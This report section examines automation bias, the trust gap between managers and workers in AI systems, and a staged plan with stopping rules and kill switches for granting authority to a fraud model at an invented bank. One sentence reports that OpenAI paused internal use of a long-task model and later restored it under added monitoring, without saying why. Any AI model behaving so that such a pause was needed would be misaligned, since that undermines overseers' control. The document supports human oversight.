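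Showing users a system's confidence has had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis list displays of uncertainty among the measures with no effect on appropriate reliance. A more elaborate display helped in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. The doctors judged six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the suggestions contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a red, amber or green light for each suggestion. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

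The light showed the average rating from three language models of different families, not ChatGPT's own confidence, so the doctors were in effect getting a second opinion. Other models may easily notice an error a researcher has planted, but they could share the mistakes ChatGPT makes by itself. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. Before copying the idea, the bank would have to test a second model on frauds its own model had missed.

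### Thinking first, feedback and training

Buçinca and colleagues studied cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice, for example by making them answer first. Raees and Papangelis rate its influence on appropriate reliance as positive, but their table doesn't include the size of the effect. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) warns that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. This happened to the analyst in the example when her score fell from 82 to 78. Making her answer first also takes time, so the bank might reserve it for decisions about large sums, such as house deposits.

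Feedback can backfire if it consists of one error after another. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants the true result after every forecast, which made them less willing to use the algorithm even though it was more accurate than they were. The bank could instead show its analysts how often they and the model were right each month, separately for each kind of payment. An analyst who learns that the model is right in 95 per cent of stolen-card cases but only 60 per cent of scam cases has a reason to change how she handles scams without abandoning the model altogether.

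The evidence on training is limited. *Does More Advice Help?* notes that lessons in AI literacy have worked only for people with certain characteristics. In the Pakistani trial, participants still showed automation bias after 20 hours of general training. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it reduced the bias. The trial also didn't test training on a particular system's known failures. The bank could try this by showing staff past payments that the model misjudged, mixed with others that it got right, since staff who saw only mistakes might learn to reject everything. It should then test them on both kinds.

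### Watching for rare errors

Suppose the bank had an analyst watch approved payments on a screen and stop any that looked wrong. At ten seconds each, she would see 2,880 in an eight-hour day. The model lets through 40 frauds a day, about one in 5,000 approved payments, so she would see one roughly every two days. If serious failures occurred at the target rate of two a day, she would see one about every seven working weeks. Watching every payment would take about 69 analysts.

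A person monitoring the system would find it hard to stay alert. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey drew on research from aviation, medicine and the military, and explained complacency and automation bias as problems of how people divide their attention. Someone who finds no errors after hours of watching may reasonably give more attention to other work.

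Her results also would not show whether she was paying attention, because an analyst who approved every payment without looking would be right 99.98 per cent of the time. The bank could test her each month by mixing 20 old frauds that the model had missed into the payments she sees. If she caught 8, the bank could estimate that she catches 40 per cent of such frauds, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 19 to 64 per cent. The planted frauds would also make the model's errors nearly three times as common, which might keep her more alert than usual.

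She can see the model's scores, so it would be a mistake to treat her as an independent second check. Suppose she would catch 80 per cent of the frauds the model missed if she couldn't see its scores, but only 20 per cent if she could see that it had scored them low. Of 40 missed frauds, 32 would then get past her instead of 8. These figures are invented, but the drop is about as large as the one among inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study.

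So an organisation needs other protection against rare errors even where the law requires human oversight. The bank's rule on large transfers to new recipients does not depend on staff staying alert. Its audit also depends less on their attention, because they phone the customer about each payment instead of waiting for something to look odd. People are better at investigating a payment that another control has stopped than at watching for rare errors themselves.

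### From the laboratory to the workplace

Most of this evidence comes from conditions unlike a bank's. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used novices, and seven used a simulated system. They also note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time. Even the trials with doctors mostly used written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out, and participants knew that a wrong answer would not harm a patient.

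Experiments also include far more errors than most organisations would tolerate. Suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases in the mammogram study and in three of six for the affected doctors in Pakistan. A real system with fewer errors would do less harm overall, but its users would get less practice at spotting them. The large drops in accuracy in these studies are therefore good evidence that professionals can follow wrong advice, but they don't reliably indicate how much harm this causes in ordinary work.

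*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in working clinics that compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. A computer program could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which the authors consider compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually suggested what the doctors would have written anyway. In that case, the trial provides little evidence of what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong.

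For one month, the bank could test its own analysts by hiding the score on every tenth payment in the review queue until they had recorded a first answer. Over 20 working days, this would give 1,000 payments, about 200 of which the model would have got wrong. Once the bank had confirmed which payments were fraudulent, it could calculate both reliance measures. It would have to repeat the test after a major update to the model, because analysts who had learned the old version's mistakes might keep looking for them in the new one.

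## Why managers and users trust the same system differently

An analyst at the bank decides whether to accept the model's answer on a single payment, while her managers decide whether the model should go on handling the other 199,500. Surveys in 2026 suggest that managers tend to trust AI more than their staff do. This difference could lead managers to keep a failing model because they don't believe the complaints about it, or lead analysts to resist a model that works well.

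### What the surveys asked

The largest reported gap comes from WalkMe, a company that sells software to help employees use other software. WalkMe's *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of executives trust AI for complex work, while 9 per cent of workers trust it enough to use it for high-impact work. The figures come from two online surveys in early 2026, one of 1,700 senior leaders and one of 2,050 office and hybrid workers, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

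As WalkMe words them, the two results concern different kinds of decision. A mistake in a complex task, such as sorting a year of expense claims, may do little harm, while a simple decision, such as releasing a house deposit, can have a large impact. The study's press release, WalkMe's *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026), uses the phrase "complex, business-critical decisions" for both groups, which makes the comparison look more exact than it is.

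The results also depend on which leaders WalkMe surveyed. They were responsible for technology strategy and spending, including spending on AI, so many were probably judging tools they had chosen themselves. In another comparison, 88 per cent of leaders believed that employees had adequate tools, while 21 per cent of employees "fully" agreed. That 21 per cent excludes employees who mostly agreed, which widens the gap.

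Charter, a workplace research and media company, found a smaller difference when it surveyed 5,002 American office workers in August 2026. Of the 503 executives, 32.8 per cent trusted AI more than their own judgement, as did 34.8 per cent of the 1,547 managers but only 16.3 per cent of the 2,952 workers who managed nobody (Peck, 2026, *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*). If these were random samples, chance could easily explain the difference between executives and managers, but not the difference between either group and the other workers.

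Everyone in Charter's survey already used AI at work, so the survey left out anyone who distrusted AI too much to use it. It also asked about work decisions in general, not critical ones. Only about a third of the executives said they trusted AI more than themselves.

Other surveys are harder to compare. Futurism describes a survey of 200 British business leaders by the market research agency 3Gem, in which 62 per cent used AI to make "most decisions" and 46 per cent relied on its advice more than on their colleagues'. There is no matching figure for employees, and the sample is so small that sampling error alone could move these percentages by about seven points.

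In a January 2024 survey for the software company Workday, 62 per cent of 1,375 leaders and 55 per cent of 4,000 employees were confident that AI would be implemented responsibly, according to WARC's *Workers have some misgivings about AI, amid software scandal*. This 7-point gap is not directly comparable with the 52-point gap WalkMe found two years later, because Workday asked about the conduct of organisations and WalkMe asked about the use of AI for particular kinds of work.

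### Taking advice and giving up control

A survey by the Indian technology company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) seems to show that leaders are far more cautious. TCS announced it in November 2026 with the headline "just 10% let AI act without human oversight". Sostav's Russian-language news item, *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*, reports a narrower finding, that 10 per cent of more than 1,300 leaders in 25 countries said their organisations let AI agents make decisions in several business functions at once without human approval.

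This figure describes what organisations allow, which may differ from what their leaders believe. A leader might be confident in an agent but forbid it to act alone because of the law, or because the company's records are too disorganised for the agent to use. A survey of 545 senior executives by the consultancy Genpact and HFS Research, reported in Express Computer's *92% of executives say Agentic AI will fundamentally change business operations*, comes closer to measuring confidence. Only 22 per cent of organisations were comfortable giving agents broad autonomy, and people still had the final say over most actions in nearly 80 per cent of them.

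An executive can trust an AI's advice more than her own judgement and still refuse to let it act alone without contradicting herself, because she can reject bad advice before it does any harm. A manager at a bank might use a model's fraud forecasts to plan next month's staffing but oppose letting it close accounts.

A different definition of autonomy produces a much higher figure. In Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), more than half of 3,600 business decision-makers said their teams' AI could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. The share ranged from 54 to 59 per cent across five categories, including software that automates routine office processes. A company whose chatbot resets passwords unaided would count towards this figure but not towards TCS's. The respondents were also reporting what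 they believed their teams' systems did, which may not be accurate.

WalkMe, Workday, Genpact and TCS all sell software or services to companies that use AI, so they have a reason to ask questions that reveal problems they can offer to solve. This does not make their figures false. None of the surveys compared managers' and users' opinions of the same system, and none measured how reliable the systems were. An independent survey that used the same questions would have both weaknesses too. If the executives and workers WalkMe surveyed had different tools in mind, both groups could be right. If they had the same tool in mind, the executives might trust it too much, the workers too little, or both.

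Little independent research addresses the gap in trust between managers and users. The experiments on individual reliance did not compare people of different ranks, though they can help test some possible causes of the gap. In *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Hill (2026) draws on a targeted but not exhaustive search of research up to late September 2026. He cites studies in which AI helped with professional writing and customer support, but cautions that they do not demonstrate better executive judgement.

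### Each group sees different cases

Suppose the bank's managers read a monthly summary of the random audit, which finds errors in about 1 per cent of payments. Most of these errors are minor, such as treating rent as a purchase. The analysts who review the 500 flagged payments each day find errors in 150 of them, or 30 per cent. In 100 of those 150, the model would have made the wrong decision, and in the other 50 its error was minor. An analyst who complains that the model is wrong nearly a third of the time and a manager who replies that it is right about 99 per cent of the time are both correct, because the analyst is describing the flagged payments and the manager is describing the randomly audited ones.

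The figures are compatible because the analysts get the payments the model is least certain about. The model makes about 2,200 errors a day across all 200,000 payments, and only 150 of those errors reach the analysts. The error rate on the remaining 199,500 payments is still about 1 per cent.

Managers and analysts each make a mistake when they apply the error rate they see to the payments the other group sees. An analyst who assumed a 30 per cent error rate across all payments would expect 60,000 errors a day. A manager who assumed a 1 per cent error rate in the review queue would expect five errors, and might suspect the analysts of looking for faults to protect their jobs.

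Analysts may even trust the model less as it improves. If an update made the model better at flagging its doubtful cases, the queue might contain 250 errors instead of 150. Analysts would then find errors in half the payments they saw, although the total number of errors had not changed and staff were correcting 100 more of them. Colleagues who answer complaints get an even more distorted view, because they hear from customers whose wages the model blocked and almost never from those it served well.

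Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were averse to it, which supports one part of this explanation. But the workplace surveys did not record how many errors each group had seen, so it is a conjecture that different samples explain the gap in those surveys, even if they explain the disagreement in the example well.

Brian Elliott, who co-led Charter's research, suggests in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) that AI is good at the summaries and high-level answers leaders need, while workers deal with specifics, where its weaknesses show. If he is right, executives and workers disagree because they give AI different tasks, and both may be judging it correctly.

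In Charter's results, 81 per cent of executives said they always or usually checked the facts in AI output before using it, compared with 71 per cent of workers. This is hard to reconcile with any explanation based on who sees the errors, because people who check more should find more errors and trust AI less. Executives may be checking easier material or overstating how much they check.

WalkMe found evidence that leaders see little of what happens below them. On average, they guessed that their organisations used 35 applications, while WalkMe's records from more than 60 organisations showed an average of 661. The comparison is rough, because WalkMe doesn't say whether the records came from those leaders' organisations. It also counted every distinct application employees opened, whereas a leader might count only those the company had bought.

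### Costs, blame and control

People who agree about how reliable a system is can still disagree about whether to rely on it if its mistakes cost them different amounts. The bank's own costs put its threshold for blocking a payment at a 2 per cent probability of fraud. But an analyst who releases a fraud may get a reprimand, while nobody notices if she delays an honest customer. If a missed fraud is 199 times as bad for her as a wrong block, her own threshold is

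1 / (1 + 199) = 0.5 per cent

A bank employee who is reprimanded for releasing fraudulent payments will hold a payment that has a 1 per cent probability of fraud, although the bank wants her to release it. She may fully accept that 99 of every 100 such payments are honest and still hold them all. Her manager may mistake this for distrust of the model.

Blame can also make people rely on a system more than they trust it. If the bank excuses analysts who make a mistake by following the model but not those who make one by overruling it, an analyst will accept scores she doubts. Predicting how accountability affects reliance therefore requires knowing which mistakes people will have to answer for.

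Charter found that executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use outputs they doubted. This is reliance without trust, so even if both groups trusted AI equally, executives might still rely on it more. Elliott says the gap is "almost certainly" because executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. That is plausible, but the published ratio doesn't test it. The ratio also doesn't show how common the behaviour is, since it would be the same if 33 per cent of executives and 10 per cent of workers did this, or 3.3 per cent and 1 per cent.

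Elliott also points to pressure on leaders to move fast and have all the answers. He describes a finance chief who puts a marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and quizzes her on the result, trusting the tool over a colleague who spent weeks on the work. The explanation is Elliott's interpretation. Charter's survey did not measure whether executives followed AI's advice on important decisions.

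Executives in Genpact's survey named regulatory exposure, damage to reputation and unclear accountability among the biggest barriers to giving agents autonomy. They seem to become cautious when they or their organisations would have to answer for the result, so high rank alone does not make people trusting.

Managers and users also answer to different people. In WalkMe's survey, 54 per cent of leaders worried that their AI investment would not deliver the required return. A manager who had to defend the bank's model to the board might be quicker to believe a good result than a bad one, though the survey does not show this.

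Managers also differ among themselves. Orgvue (2026), which sells software for planning organisations, surveyed 1,166 senior decision-makers and found that 74 per cent of executives thought it highly likely that AI would transform their organisation within a year, compared with 47 per cent of senior managers. The question was about expectations, not trust, but a survey that compared only "leaders" and "workers" would have hidden this difference by counting both groups as leaders.

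Another possible cause is the power to overrule the system. An executive who asks a chatbot for advice can ignore the answer, while a call-centre worker at the bank may have to explain a block that she thinks is wrong and can't lift. Dietvorst and colleagues' follow-up, in which people could modify an algorithm's forecasts, suggests that such control matters. This explanation for the difference between ranks is still a conjecture, because the published survey results do not show who could overrule the AI they used.

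### Distrust of the employer

Some apparent distrust of AI may be distrust of the people introducing it. In Workday's survey, 42 per cent of employees thought their company did not clearly understand which systems needed human intervention. An employee could agree with that and still think the systems were excellent.

Employees may also hide their trust if they fear for their jobs. In Orgvue's survey, 63 per cent of executives expected redundancies within six months, but only 44 per cent of senior managers knew about such plans, so people lower down probably knew even less. An analyst who suspected that praising the model would help justify her dismissal would have good reason to keep quiet. Charter's researchers interviewed 91 workers and found, as Peck describes it, that the better the workers became with AI, the more they realised how much an employer could do without them.

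There is no direct evidence of how much this contributes to the gap. The bank could investigate by comparing what analysts say about the model with what they do in the test with hidden scores. If an analyst calls the model useless but regularly changes her answer to match it, and is usually right to do so, her complaint may be about something other than its accuracy. Her manager should ask what she expects the bank to do with the model next.

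### How warnings get lost

Managers may also trust a system too much because its problems disappear from the reports they read. Hill describes how this can happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. At each step, some of the assumptions, doubts or disagreements may be lost, which Hill calls "qualification attrition".

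At the bank, an analyst might write that the model catches 80 per cent of known frauds, that victims of scams often report them weeks later, and that the test did not include Christmas. The summary might keep the figure but add only that results for scams are still provisional. The briefing might state that the model catches 80 per cent of frauds, with no caveats and without the word "known". An executive who read only the briefing could approve the model for scams in December without knowing that the analyst had the least evidence for that use.

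Hill points out that warnings about a system can fail to reach the person who decides, even when everyone in the organisation understands how the system works. The person approving an opaque system can sometimes still see the evidence for it and its known limits, so this problem is different from opacity. Length isn't the cause either, because important doubts can fit in a one-page briefing or be buried in a long report. But Hill's paper offers a theory to test and has no data on how often warnings get lost.

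Surveys provide indirect evidence that staff withhold information about AI from their managers. International Business Times' *Executives Are Twice As Likely As Workers To Trust AI* (2026) reports Charter's finding that 36 per cent of AI users had concealed their use of it from a manager, colleague or client, most often for fear of seeming incompetent. In WalkMe's survey, 45 per cent of workers had used unapproved AI tools in the previous 30 days, and 78 per cent of executives wanted to discipline people for doing so. To report a serious error in such a tool, a worker would have to admit to using it. However, these surveys did not ask whether workers had hidden errors.

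Managers do hear some bad news, or at least suspect it. In the survey described by Help Net Security, 87 per cent of decision-makers said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control its use of AI, and 45 per cent believed their people used AI output without checking it. Managers who approved a system aren't necessarily complacent about it.

The British Post Office scandal, which WARC recalls in its article on Workday's survey, shows how much harm an organisation can do when it believes its software over the people using it. A fault in an ordinary accounting system, not one built with machine learning, led to false accusations of theft and accounting fraud against thousands of sub-postmasters, who run local branches. A sub-postmaster who knew she had taken nothing had strong evidence that the software was wrong, but she could not prove this to someone who saw only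 the accounts. Many such cases together were much stronger evidence of a fault than any one of them.

### Giving both groups the same evidence

Managers and analysts at the bank don't need to trust the model equally, because they use it for different decisions. A manager can reasonably let it handle most payments while an analyst checks nearly every answer in her queue. But they should agree on how often it is wrong, and on which payments. The surveys and Hill's theory suggest several ways to reach that agreement but don't test them.

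The bank could start by giving both groups the same page of results. The table uses the invented figures for a typical day. It counts only the wrong decisions (missed frauds and wrong blocks) that the model would make without help from staff, and its rows overlap.

| Payments | Number a day | Wrong decisions | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All payments | 200,000 | 240 | 0.12% |
| Those the model would let through | 199,640 | 40 | 0.02% |
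| Those the model would block | 360 | 200 | 56% |
| The 500 it is least certain about | 500 | 100 | 20% |

A single quoted error rate could be any of these four, or the 1 or 30 per cent that include minor errors. The page should therefore show which payments and errors each figure covers. It should also separate stolen cards from scams and list serious failures on their own, since one emptied account matters more than a hundred mislabelled payments. For small groups, such as house deposits, it should give the number of cases as well as the percentage. One error in four deposits is 25 per cent, but four deposits are too few to reliably predict the error rate for the next hundred.

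People may still trust what they see every day more than figures in a table. The bank could rotate analysts between the random and the flagged payments at little cost. An analyst who spent a week on random payments would find errors in about one in 90. Managers could review 20 payments of each kind every few months. They would find about six errors among the flagged payments and usually none among the random ones. This would help them understand both the analysts' complaints and the monthly summary.

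If the two groups then agree on the figures but still disagree about relying on the model, the samples they see are probably not the cause, so the bank should ask what each group stands to lose. If analysts are holding honest payments to avoid a reprimand, more evidence about the model's accuracy won't change their behaviour, but judging them on both kinds of mistake might.

To keep warnings from getting lost, the analyst who wrote an assessment could list the few conditions it depends on, such as the test not including Christmas payments. The list would go unchanged to whoever approves the decision, even if people or AI systems shortened everything else. The analyst should also see the final briefing before the meeting and be able to add a correction.

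Staff also need a protected way to report errors. At the bank, reports could go to the auditors rather than the managers who chose the model. An honest report should not count against the person who made it, even if it reveals that she followed a wrong score or used an unapproved tool. She should get a reply, and managers should regularly see a list of all reports, including those the auditors rejected.

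The bank can't calculate an error rate from these reports, because people report only what they happen to notice. But if three call-centre workers each report a customer who paid a false builder, the auditors know where to look next, long before their random sample is likely to find such a case. Every few months, the bank could pick ten reported errors and ask the managers responsible for the model what they know about each one. If the managers haven't heard of most of them, the reports are still not reaching the people who can act on them.

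## Granting, limiting and withdrawing the system's authority

Even when managers and analysts agree on how often the model is wrong, they still have to decide how much it may do. The bank can give the model authority over the 200,000 payments in stages rather than all at once, and collect evidence at each stage that the previous one couldn't provide. The bank can also write down in advance what would make it withdraw that authority.

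### From running unseen to acting alone

Suppose written rules now pick out 480 payments a day for analysts to check, and 120 of these are fraudulent. The rules therefore miss 80 of the day's 200 frauds, while the model would miss 40. The hold on large transfers to new recipients applies with either system, but four of the frauds the rules miss each day still count as serious failures. The bank wants no more than two a day from the model. These figures are invented, like those in the table.

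| Stage | What the model does | What permits the next stage | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unseen | Scores payments while the old rules decide | 30,000 random checks without a serious failure, and fewer frauds missed than under the rules | It has no authority to lose, but the bank can reject it or have it retrained |
| Advising | Proposes blocks for analysts to decide | Its proposals would have been acceptable without the analysts' corrections | Analysts do worse with it than with the old rules |
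| Acting within limits | Decides payments of up to £10,000 by itself | 90 days within target, and good unseen results on larger payments | Breach of a stopping rule, or an untested update |
| Acting alone | Decides payments of any size | | The same, or a failed test of the fallback |

The 30,000 checks, which take 60 days, are enough only if the hold also catches at least nine in ten of the serious frauds that the model misses. If the hold catches 29 out of 29, the bank has good evidence that it meets this standard, because a hold that caught fewer than nine in ten would catch all 29 less than 5 per cent of the time.

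Running the model unseen gives an unusually clean record of its accuracy, because payments it would have stopped can still go through and turn out to be fraudulent or legitimate. But over 60 days of waiting, the old rules miss about 2,400 more frauds than the model would. The model's results may also get worse once it can block payments, because fraudsters will then have a reason to work out what it blocks.

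At the advising stage, analysts don't have time to check both the 480 payments the rules flag each day and the 360 blocks the model proposes. The bank could divide its customers at random and have analysts work from the rules for one half and from the model for the other, for a total of about 420 payments a day. Like the Swedish screening trial, this compares two procedures over the same period. If the model's half does better, the bank still can't conclude that the analysts are unnecessary, because they will have corrected some of the model's mistakes. To judge whether they are needed, the bank has to calculate what would have happened if every proposed block had gone ahead.

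Good results on small payments are weak evidence about large ones, which may attract different kinds of fraud. While the model decides payments of up to £10,000, it can keep running unseen on larger ones. The bank can raise the limit in steps. The random audit and the hold on large transfers continue even when the model acts alone.

The organisation should restart the approval process for each new version of the system. If a supplier updates its model every 90 days and a bank tests each version for 60 days, the new version can run without its decisions being used while the old one continues to make the real decisions. The bank's contract must let it keep using the old version for those 60 days.

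### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a particular use of a system is safe enough. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, covering autonomous systems with learned components. Under their approach, whoever writes the case has to label any unjustified claim as an assumption.

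"The model is safe" is too vague to test. The bank could claim instead that the model can decide payments of up to £10,000 for the next 90 days with no more than two serious frauds getting through a day. It could then divide this into four smaller claims:

- the model by itself misses no more than 20 serious frauds a day
- the hold catches nine in ten of those
- staff would notice a sudden change within two days
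- the bank could return to the old rules within an hour.

The random checks support the claim about the model, and a practice switch to the old rules would support the claim about returning to them. Someone also has to justify the assumption, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim, that the four claims together are enough. For example, none of the four covers the possibility that the hold works well in the test but does badly later because customers have learned to click through its warning and confirm fraudulent transfers.

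Reasons a claim might fail are called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as ten reports of emptied accounts in one day. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. If auditors skipped every customer who didn't answer the phone, the 30,000 checks would be weaker evidence even if the model were excellent.

Doubt about whether the sample was fair can matter more than the statistics. Suppose a Bayesian calculation gives the bank 95 per cent confidence that the model meets its target, assuming a fair sample, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the sample was unfair. An unfair sample might have hidden a bad model, so the bank's overall confidence could be as low as 0.9 × 95, or 85.5 per cent. More checks of the same kind could raise the 95 towards 100, but they couldn't guarantee an overall figure above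 90. The bank would do better to spend the time finding the customers who hadn't answered.

Bloomfield and colleagues say that how to combine such doubts numerically is still a research question. Assessors often just work on each doubt until they judge that it no longer matters. A safety case is therefore only as reliable as the judgement of its assessors, who may have spent a year building the system.

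### Independent challenge

Someone who did not write the case should look for its defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. They also invited outside experts to two workshops to find weaknesses in their own templates.

American bank regulators call this "effective challenge". According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), the challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. Standing matters because a consultant may report a fault accurately, but nothing will happen if no manager has to reply. The bank could give its head of audit the power to delay the next stage until the managers responsible for the model have answered her objections.

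Even a capable reviewer can end up signing whatever she is given. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, which discusses people who delegate work to AI agents, Lumbroso (2026) warns that an explanation may be designed to win approval instead of helping the reader understand. He proposes that every important decision state its falsifier, the result that would have reversed it. His format records this along with the options, the recommendation, the rationale and the confidence.

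Lumbroso also suggests testing such records by giving one to a second reader, changing one circumstance, and asking her to predict what would happen. If the bank has written only that the model will remain "under close supervision", she can't tell what the bank would do after 30 serious frauds in a week. His evidence that the format works comes mostly from his own projects, offered as illustrations without a comparison group, but the test takes someone at the bank only an hour.

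Decisions to overrule a system need reasons too. Lumbroso discusses a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges treated identical risk scores differently, and the differences correlated with race. The judges did not have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, and researchers found the pattern only when they later analysed the sentences as a group.

### Limits on value, volume and reversibility

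Some limits protect customers even if all the evidence about the model turns out to be wrong. If a faulty update made the model block every payment, a bank that capped it at 500 blocks a day would have 500 affected customers instead of 200,000. Once the model reaches the cap, the old rules should take over for the rest of the day. If payments went through unchecked instead, a fraudster could use up the cap with small, suspicious-looking payments before sending the ones he cared about.

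A thief can easily get around a £10,000 limit on each payment by splitting £50,000 into five payments. The limit should therefore apply to a customer's total for the day. It also prevents the model from deciding on most house deposits.

A bank can lift a block on a payment within hours, but it often can't recover money that has left. The system therefore needs tighter limits on approving payments than on blocking them, even though blocking looks more drastic. A 24-hour delay on large transfers gives the bank time to reverse an approval, but it also makes honest customers wait. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, American examiners may likewise look more closely at AI systems that release fraud holds.

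A company can commit a lot of money before it learns the results of its decisions, as the American property website Zillow found in 2021. Its Zillow Offers business bought houses, repaired them and resold them, using an algorithm to help set the purchase prices. From July to September it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. Zillow paused new purchases in October, and in November it said it would close the business, write down the value of its houses by $304 million and cut about a quarter of its staff.

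Zillow blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, but press reports described managers raising offers to buy more houses, so the algorithm may not have been the only cause. The pause did not reduce the thousands of houses that Zillow already owned. A cap on unsold houses would have limited the damage better than a cap on daily purchases, because it would have slowed buying as soon as sales fell behind. The bank has a similar backlog of payments whose outcome it doesn't yet know. If victims take three weeks to notice a false builder, the model will have approved three weeks of such payments before the first complaint.

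### Stopping rules

The bank should write a stopping rule before the model goes live. The rule sets out what the bank will measure, the level at which it will act, who will act and what they will do.

The bank should withdraw the model only if it is probably doing worse than the old rules would. If the model misses its target but still does better than the rules, the bank should keep it and add protection, such as the 24-hour delay. For example, a model that lets through three serious frauds a day has missed its target of two, but the old rules let through four, so going back to them would let fraudsters empty one more account a day.

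At two serious frauds a day, the bank expects 14 a week, and chance alone would produce a week with 24 or more about once in two years. The bank could add the delay when the weekly count reaches 24 and return to the old rules when it reaches 28, the weekly figure under those rules. Nearly all frauds in this example are below £10,000, so the bank can use the same figures while the model has its value limit. Some victims never report their losses, but that also affects the record of the old rules.

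A week is too long to wait if the model fails suddenly. Suppose the duty manager sees signs that serious frauds have jumped to 20 a day. If she returns to the old rules when the model is working, two more customers a day will have their accounts emptied, but if she leaves a failing model in place, 16 more will. By the same reasoning as for blocking a payment, she should return to the old rules when the probability of such a failure exceeds 2 / (2 + 16), or about 11 per cent. She will often switch when the model was working, and the bank shouldn't blame her for that.

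Reuters reported in October 2026 that American regulators were asking banks how they could shut down autonomous systems (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times). In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, the consultant Sumeet Chabria says that banks need a rehearsed plan for using a kill switch, covering who has the authority, what triggers the switch, what the fallback is, and who tells the regulator and the customers. A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights adds that managers effectively have no switch if they would never use it because doing so would stop essential work.

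The rule should also cover how the bank restores the model's authority. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks, and it later restored access under added monitoring. Better monitoring can justify restoring limited access, because people are likely to notice the next problem sooner, but it doesn't show that the model has stopped doing whatever led to the pause. To check whether its own model still makes the same mistakes, the bank would have to run it on the payments the model had misjudged and on new ones like them. The bank should then return the model to the advising stage, where analysts can stop a repeated mistake before it reaches a customer.

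### Whether a fallback can survive disuse

A fallback gets worse when nobody uses it. The bank's old rules describe the frauds that were common when they were written, and fraudsters have since changed their methods. The bank can easily track this decline by reversing the original arrangement and running the rules in the background while the model makes the decisions. If the rules would now catch only 60 frauds a day instead of 120, the bank has to update them, and it should be slower to withdraw the model until it has done so.

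Staff are harder to keep ready. The classic objection, from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is that automation takes away the routine work on which people practise, but they still have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong.

There is some evidence that people lose skills when they rely on automation. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner,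 Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand control had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

If the same is true at the bank, analysts will still know how to release a payment but may get worse at recognising a customer who is being deceived. The random audit gives them little practice at this because it contains far fewer frauds than the 500 flagged payments. If the bank stopped checking flagged payments to save money once the model was working well, it would lose both its reviewers and its fallback.

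Regular drills help the bank learn whether it could manage without the model. For half a day each quarter, analysts could work from the old rules with the model switched off. This would let through about 20 extra frauds, and one extra customer would lose most of her money. The bank could avoid this harm in most drills by leaving the model running as a backup, but it would then learn less.

Drills don't fully answer the objection, since two days' practice a year may not maintain a skill that people once used every day. The bank therefore has to count the salaries of enough practised analysts as part of the model's cost. If it won't pay them, it needs a fallback that requires less judgement, such as delaying every transfer to a new recipient for a day. The delay would annoy many honest customers, but it would work even if no one at the bank remembered how to interview a fraud victim. If neither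 option is practical, the bank shouldn't let the model take over a task that must continue without interruption.

### A decision record for the bank

The bank's decision, in a form based on Lumbroso's, could fit on one page. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options | Keep the old rules; have analysts approve every block; let the model decide payments up to £10,000; let it decide all payments |
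| Recommendation | Let the model decide payments up to £10,000 per customer per day, for 90 days |
| Rationale | No serious failure in 30,000 random checks; the hold caught 29 of the 29 serious frauds that the model missed; the model misses 40 frauds a day and the rules miss 80 |
| Confidence | About 85 per cent that no more than two serious frauds a day will get through; the main doubt concerns customers whom auditors couldn't reach |
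| Falsifier | 24 serious frauds in a week: delay large transfers. 28 in a week, or an update without notice: return to the old rules |
| Other limits | 500 blocks a day, then the old rules take over; a person reviews a disputed block within an hour |
| Who can stop it | The duty manager, at any hour, without asking anyone |
| Fallback | The old rules and 480 checks a day; analysts took 40 minutes to switch in the last drill |
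| Objection from audit | The test did not include Christmas. Reply: the 90 days end in November |
| Return after a stop | Audit decides; the model restarts at the advising stage |

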